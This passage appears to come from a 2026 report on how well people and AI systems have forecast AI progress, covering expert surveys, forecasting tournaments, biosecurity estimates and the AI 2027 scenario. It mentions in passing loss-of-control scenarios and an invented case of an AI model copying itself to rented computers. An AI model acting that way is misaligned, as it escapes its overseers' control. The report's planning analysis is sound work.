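Nobody can score those dates yet, but the researchers also answered questions about narrower milestones. One was solving a long-standing mathematical problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The 2023 respondents thought this was 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. When more than 1,000 researchers answered again in December 2024, their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent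 AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. This was no earlier than the 2023 estimate, despite another year of progress.

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of less famous open problems. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late for a milestone that was less than two years away.

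Some respondents presumably gave an early solution a fair chance, since a median date allows for earlier ones. But people who followed the field closely also did not expect one. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and expects rapid progress, had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

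### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers hoped to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions could show whose long-term views to trust.

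By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four concerned AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
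| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants were sceptical of some technologies but too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

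Across the 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Assuming no change would have been a terrible forecast for AI, where participants also made large errors, but most of the questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

An invented example shows the effect. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that 34 of 38 events don't happen and that the other four, all about AI, do. Someone who gives each of the 34 a 15% chance and each of the four a 10% chance has an average score of

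(34 × 0.15² + 4 × 0.90²) / 38 ≈ 0.105.

A rule that gives every event a probability of zero also scores 4/38, or 0.105. The person's AI forecasts are slightly less wrong than the rule's, but the person loses that advantage by giving the other events some chance of happening. A trend rule that gave the AI events a probability of 50% and the others zero would score 0.026. A good average on such a set of questions is therefore little evidence that a forecaster understands AI.

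The tournament didn't show whose long-term views to trust. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. More evidence will come in 2030, when the next set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

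### A panel that answers every month

A single survey soon goes out of date. Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a new set of questions each month. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

The frequent rounds have shown how quickly forecasts can become outdated. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the score was imprecise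 because it meant solving 5 of 15 problems, but the panel had still expected it to take five years.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

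Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every 7 months, which was the long-run trend. At the faster recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 7.5 hours in the same period. The experts' next answer implied a sharp slowdown, because they gave an 8-hour horizon even odds of arriving by 2030. Even at one doubling every 7 months, the horizon would grow from 3.4 to 8 hours by about September 2027.

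Between the first round and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts raised their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. These revisions are fairly small, given that AI had repeatedly exceeded their forecasts during those nine months.

### Todd's scoring, and forecasts that were right

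In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and Todd thinks that what they promised within 6 months typically took 6 to 18 months.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected more progress than most members, but still underestimated it in two of five formal forecasts. For FrontierMath, the advanced mathematics benchmark, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but by Todd's count AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The other three outcomes, including an 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, were within Todd's ranges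 or on course to be.

Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may be too high.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by this time. They were wrong about how fast the models would improve, which is consistent with Sarma and colleagues' distinction between model progress and the spread of its economic effects.

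Todd's scorecard is informal. It covers questions that interested Todd, the year was not over, and progress was unusually fast during the 18 months. Its favourable verdict on company leaders also depends on how much credit to give predictions that come true late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks a prediction as missed if it hasn't come true by its date, and by September 2026 only one of its five settled predictions had come true. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce, all dated 2025. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its hit rate isn't typical. AI did write most of the leading companies' software by mid-2026, so Amodei's prediction was perhaps a year early, while Musk's was much further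 off.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers of 421 people, who as a group predicted most benchmarks well. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited them mostly through its newsletter and social media. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
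|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

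These respondents were enthusiasts, and some had seen the latest results, such as the jump from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath with OpenAI's o3, before they answered. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. The respondents' good record on benchmarks suggests that familiarity with recent results matters more for one-year forecasts than a doctorate or a general talent for forecasting. This familiarity helped less with forecasts of revenue or hacking, where some respondents had thought companies would avoid publishing alarming scores.

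### Forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic

In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect AI capabilities with the harm they might do. A panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the probability that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate assuming language models had reached each of 13 capabilities, and again with certain mitigations in place.

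One of the capabilities was matching the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% without any assumption about AI, and at 1.5% if a model reached this threshold. The generalists gave similar answers.

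Most participants thought no model would pass it until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the best team. A second capability on the list, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats, had probably arrived too. A government that trusted the forecast and needed 24 months to pass a law on DNA orders might have planned to start in 2028, three years after the capability appeared.

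The panel was more hopeful about mitigations. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two measures were also in place. One was to keep the leading models' weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The other was to legally require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought the two measures together would remove nearly nine tenths of the added risk. Their estimate assumes that the measures work and that everybody applies them, so it isn't evidence that anyone could put them in place in time.

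In a later experiment, forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with earlier predictions from 77 forecasters. The median forecast was that 12% would complete all three tasks without a language model and 27% with one. The actual figures were 6.6% (about five people) and 5.2% (about four). Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

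So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models. It does show that models with high scores on questions about experiments had not yet made novices competent in the laboratory. The forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their estimate would be 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with a model and 5% without.

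The two studies' estimates are hard to reconcile. The first panel estimated that the annual risk would be 1.5% once a model matched the virologists. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters at least four months after o3 had done so, and the median was still 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. The two groups of forecasters were different, and some in the second may not have heard of the result. Forecasters may also react much more strongly to a capability when they imagine it than once it is ordinary news. A planner should probably trust the ranking of the scenarios more than the percentages.

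### Why most of the errors ran in one direction

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, where the status quo usually lasts. Expecting little change makes forecasts more accurate on those questions but less accurate on AI benchmarks. Domain experts assigned higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, but the virologists' poor forecasts of the laboratory trial suggest that knowing a subject doesn't make someone better at forecasting in general.

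Todd gives two more specific causes. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. Todd had also been thinking in percentage points, and hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

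The outcomes being forecast also share causes. If AI research speeds up, scores in mathematics, programming and virology all rise sooner than expected, so ten forecasts that were too low may reflect one mistake. For the same reason, panels could all be too optimistic when progress slows.

For laboratory work, clean energy and public opinion, by contrast, several forecasts expected faster change than occurred. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sees a similar divide among forecasters known for taking AI trends seriously, who did well on capabilities and worse on politics and culture. Moving every forecast two years later or earlier would therefore correct some errors and make others worse.

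### How the wording changes the answer

Some researchers in the 2023 survey gave a date for "full automation of labor" instead of high-level machine intelligence. The first means that machines can perform every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the second that they can perform every task. Sarma and colleagues note that the median estimates differed by more than 69 years, although the dates should be close because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

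The form in which respondents give a forecast can affect their answers. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, half of the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, while the other half gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts keeps both forms because earlier surveys had shown that such choices affect the results. Some answers vary less, as with three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over the future, which had medians of 5% or 10%.

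Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems also depend on small differences in wording. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one by 2040. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, required the AI to operate independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median forecast in mid-2026 was December 2035. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician posted would fit the panel's wording, since Claude assisted, but would not meet Metaculus' requirement that the AI operate independently. The Metaculus question could also stay open for years after a proof is finished, because journals are slow.

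A question can also combine too many outcomes. *Introducing LEAP* describes a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, finds cures for cancer, outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into weeks. A forecaster who expects AI to outcompete software engineers but not to write prize-worthy novels has no good way to answer. A much more useful question for someone protecting a water utility is when an AI agent will break into a specified replica plant, given a stated budget and number of attempts.

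### What combining forecasts adds

In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecast. Combining them cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but errors that everyone shares remain. If each forecast has an error with variance σ² and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the average of *n* forecasts has an error with variance

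σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 and each has variance σ², the variance of their average error is 0.525σ² for 20 people and about 0.5σ² for 2,000, so the extra 1,980 people hardly help. This may be why a survey of more than 1,000 researchers could be wrong by decades, and why even the tournament's median forecasts did not clearly beat the trend line.

The result also depends on how forecasts are combined. If three people give an event a 10%, 20% and 80% chance, the median is 20% and the mean is 37%. For the researcher survey, AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. Metaculus gives more weight to people with good records and then "extremises" the result, moving it further from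 50%. The reasoning is that if several people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence may justify more than 70%.

Combining forecasts into one figure can hide disagreement that planners need to see. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If a mitigation has a long lead time, planners may do better to use the date by which a quarter of the panel expects the capability, rather than the median date.

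Panels can also identify what would settle a disagreement. In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When participants assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would be able to do such projects, which researchers can test.

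The two groups remained far apart on what would follow. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme social outcomes was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but acceleration has since become easier to believe. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

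### AI systems as forecasters

Human panels take weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so an accurate AI forecaster would be useful even if it were no better than people. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reported that language models had overtaken the average of an online crowd but still trailed experts. Whether they had caught up with superforecasters was publicly disputed in 2026.

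The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark. Every two weeks, AI systems receive new questions of two kinds, which count equally. Dataset questions ask about series such as share prices, and market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of a market question about whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause 100 military casualties within four months.

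In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute had used a linear extrapolation to project parity around late 2026, which was a few months too late. Its human panel's forecasts were further off, with median predictions of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

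Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their answers. The institute compares those forecasts with AI answers to newer questions using a statistical adjustment, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also thinks many of the questions reward looking up data more than judgement. Its earlier reply, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, notes that some superforecasters who predicted an early AI win had added that it would mean little.

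Another of its objections is that AI systems may simply copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked this for all 527 forecasters on the benchmark. Of those with enough market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Copying is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but on this evidence the superforecasters did not reliably improve on the price either.

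Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison of forecasts for US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and superforecasters beat it. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied probability was a little over 90%. The cut happened, but one correct forecast is little evidence of whether such certainty is justified.

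Metaculus runs a fairer test, collecting new human forecasts each season that the AI systems can't see. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 contest, four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weak forecasters to a group can make it much worse.

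Good Judgment is right that the July comparison had an outdated baseline, but the Metaculus results don't have that problem and point to near-parity. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but changed position in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of what happens is unpredictable. Near-parity is consistent with that prediction, and the next year or two of results should test it.

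The clearest advantage of AI forecasters so far is their low cost. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI system whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, consulted 212 sources and used $8 of credits. It gave a 7% chance, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. At that price, the water utility's planners could repeat their forecast every week and see how it changed with each new model.

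They would still need to check such a system's record on AI questions. Both benchmarks consist largely of questions that are settled within months, and superforecasters gave the actual outcomes in AI an average probability of 9.7%, so matching them is weak evidence that a system can forecast AI well.

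## Scenarios, exercises and planning without a single forecast

A scenario describes how an event would happen and who would have to respond. A panel can give the event a 10% chance without working out either. Some forecasters write one scenario in great detail and try to make it accurate. Others think nobody can predict AI well enough for that, and want governments to prepare for many scenarios without asking which is most likely.

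### Writing AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain. During 2027, its AI systems take over its programming, then its research, and finally become superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranked first in the all-time standings of RAND's forecasting initiative. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the draft to make it more readable.

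The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and repeated the process. Existing trends informed the numbers, such as the 4 × 10²⁷ operations needed to train OpenBrain's Agent-1, 200 times as many as for GPT-4. But trends can't show how a president or a rival company would react, so the team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies and decide what to do as events unfold. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical research.

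In the first ending, the race between developers continues and goes badly. The team did not plan this ending, and afterwards wrote a more hopeful branch in which development slows down. Because both branches start from roughly the same premises, comparing them shows what difference a decision in 2027 might make, but not what the world would look like if AI had progressed much more slowly until then.

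Writing forwards like this tends to produce early dates. Suppose a story has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking 6 months, a 30% chance of taking 12 and a 20% chance of taking 24. A writer who always picks the most likely duration will finish the story in 24 months. But all four steps go that fast only 6% of the time, and the median is 42 months, because delays can be much longer than any time saved. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

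### How the scenario has fared

Kokotajlo had written a less ambitious version, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, it correctly predicted that models would reason step by step in writing, that developers would gain from giving models more computing power when they are used, that governments would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, and that training runs would cost $100 million. It got many other things wrong, and expected AI propaganda to have more effect than it has had. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that it reads like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Its record is impressive, though people remember this scenario partly because it did well.

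*AI 2027* is a fairer test, since its readers knew from the start what to check. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) express the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the story. If a change that takes 12 months in the story takes 16 in reality, the pace is 75%. They estimated about 65% for 2025, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 with more data. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

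| In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months, on Epoch AI's index |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
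| Leading company secure against major criminal groups and insiders by mid-2026 | Not achieved by August |

In the story, AI is about to take over OpenBrain's programming at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 70 to 90% of the story's pace, reaching that point would take 23 to 30 months, which gives a date between March and October 2027. This assumes a constant pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff to grow more slowly in future, which would push the date back, not counting any help from AI itself.

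A single average also hides how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most to the plot. In August, this speed-up was much further behind the scenario than revenue or benchmarks were. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that it was five months ahead.

An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that essentially all the events the scenario placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September, but added that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The accuracy of the early chapters is weak evidence about the later ones, because the early predictions covered only a few months and mostly continued existing trends, whereas the chapters on late 2027 depend on how AI systems would behave once they are more capable than their developers.

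### Dates that moved out and back

The team has revised its dates several times. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. The forecast dates for narrower milestones then moved earlier.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
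| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone, reached when the company would choose AI alone over the world's best researchers working without AI. The dates have therefore moved by more than they appear to in the table.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo now expected them to double every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. At one doubling every 4 months, this cut alone brings the date forward by about 6 months.

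By August the team preferred a different method, based on the factor *u* by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put *u* at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the level needed for an automated coder at 20, so *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. But the present value of *u* is not well known. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, while a METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2 and probably underestimated it. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a starting value of 4 gives September 2027 and one of 1.2 gives May 2029.

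The November revision came less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to mean that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. In even the most aggressive version of their August model, this had less than a 4% chance. The whole team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Its members give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

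Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the METR report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually think the delay will come after AI research is automated, for example because AI systems need data from other fields that is slow to collect, so they have no reason to change their minds because of the report. This is a strong objection to the 35 to 65% figure but a much weaker one to the forecast for AI research itself.

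Sarma and colleagues think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little operationally, because both dates are far earlier than most experts expected five years ago. That view is reasonable for an official deciding whether to take the subject seriously. It is less reasonable for a water utility that needs 36 months to replace its pump controllers, because the three-year difference equals its entire lead time.

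### What a vivid story can crowd out

A memorable scenario can draw attention away from other dangers. Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that stories of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of terrorism before the September 2001 attacks, and that warnings about AI now repeat the mistake. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat attacks with conventional weapons as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire experts in terrorism.

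Lawson's historical claim is hard to test, because nobody can know what officials would have noticed if they had heard fewer stories about technology. The general worry is still sound, because each added detail makes a story easier to remember but less likely to come true as a whole. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which is a sensible remedy if planners read those too.

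A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, and sometimes that nobody is responsible for stopping it. No matter how detailed it is, it can't show how probable the chain is or that planners have thought of all the others. It also can't show that a defence would work, because that requires testing the defence.

### Working back from a disaster

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that a disaster has already happened and asks what caused it. People often find it easier to explain a failure than to list everything that might go wrong. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors of models and governments might contribute to such an attack, and ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine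 falsifiable predictions about how the first one may occur.

These predictions describe how an attack would happen, so anyone can check them after one has happened. If people heed the warning and correct the mistakes in time, there may never be an attack to check the predictions against, and a method that works well could have no track record.

The results of a pre-mortem depend heavily on which disaster the team imagines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects AI's effects on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A pre-mortem of one large attack would miss most of these effects.

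It also helps to describe a disaster as a chain of steps. *Dark Speculation* (2025) does this for a biological attack, starting from the observation that few people both know how to make such a weapon and want to use one. AI could give the necessary skills to people who want to use one but don't know how to make it. Planners can then look for steps to interrupt, as in Bernardi and colleagues' approach to adaptation.

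In the invented water-pump case, the utility's managers might assume that in month 30 the town has been without water for three days, then work out why. The attacker used an open-weight model, so the AI company's filter made no difference. The new controllers were not due until month 36. The employees who knew how to work the valves by hand had retired. Managers can fix this last problem within weeks, and no forecast of AI progress would have revealed it.

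### Planning under deep uncertainty

Planners face deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is such a case and that governments still plan for it by predicting first and acting afterwards. Britain's risk assessment, for example, ranks threats by likelihood and impact. It leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away and those that officials expect to happen less than once in 100,000 years. The national risk register also treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden emergency.

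Mengesha and colleagues draw their main warning from pandemic planning. Influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people without symptoms could pass on. The plans had not anticipated this, and in their judgment that made the response ineffective. The forecast correctly identified the kind of disaster but missed a detail on which the plans depended. The capacity to test very large numbers of people would have been useful against either virus.

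In *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, the Government Office for Science describes five possible worlds, including a "Slow Burn" and a "Take-off", rather than making a single forecast. Mengesha and colleagues object that the report doesn't work out what the government would have to be able to do in these worlds.

### From scenarios to government capabilities

Their alternative is a large table with scenarios on one axis and government capabilities, meaning things a government can do, on the other. The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class, the team picks three yes-or-no questions in advance, which gives eight combinations of answers, and looks for a published scenario to fit each combination. For cyber threats, the questions are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people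 have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. If several scenarios fit a combination, the team prefers the more severe.

The aim in choosing scenarios is variety, regardless of likelihood. A set chosen without a plan can easily be lopsided. Of the 15 scenarios that the US government used to plan for emergencies in the 2000s, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorism.

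The new library has 28 scenarios. The team then lists 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system by acting on the computing power it uses. For every pair of scenario and capability, raters first answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the capability meet a need that the scenario creates?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
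- Would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

Next they rate its effectiveness and its harm to others from 1 to 3. Each scenario also has a severity from 1 to 3. The invented ratings below are for a power to make cloud companies cut off a customer's computers.

| Invented scenario | Severity | Effectiveness | Harm to others | Substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
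| AI model copies itself to rented computers | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| AI agents attack several banks | 2 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Criminals attack a town's water pumps | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Someone publishes the design of a virus | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings without needing a probability or a date. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective and does less than the highest level of harm. The power to cut off computers passes in two of the four scenarios, the banks and the pumps. If the government counts only decisive help (an effectiveness of 3, with the same limit on harm), the power passes only for the banks. If it accepts only the lowest level of harm, the power passes only for the pumps. Another rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least moderately effective and has no substitute.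 Under that rule, the power passes for the self-copying model and the banks, or for the self-copying model alone if the government considers only the worst disasters.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and they present the results as illustrations. Most rules gave a similar ranking, with two kinds of coordination, mobilising the right institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries, near the top. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive help, under which mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%, the highest share.

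If the ranking holds up, a government could start on the leading items before its ministers agree on how much risk to accept. But the rankings agree partly because the rules overlap. Any scenario that passes the decisive-help rule or the lowest-harm rule also passes the no-regret rule, and all of the rules require at least moderate effectiveness. A broad item such as "mobilise institutions" is also likely to seem moderately useful in almost any crisis. The decisive-help rule requires more than moderate effectiveness, and it produced a different ranking.

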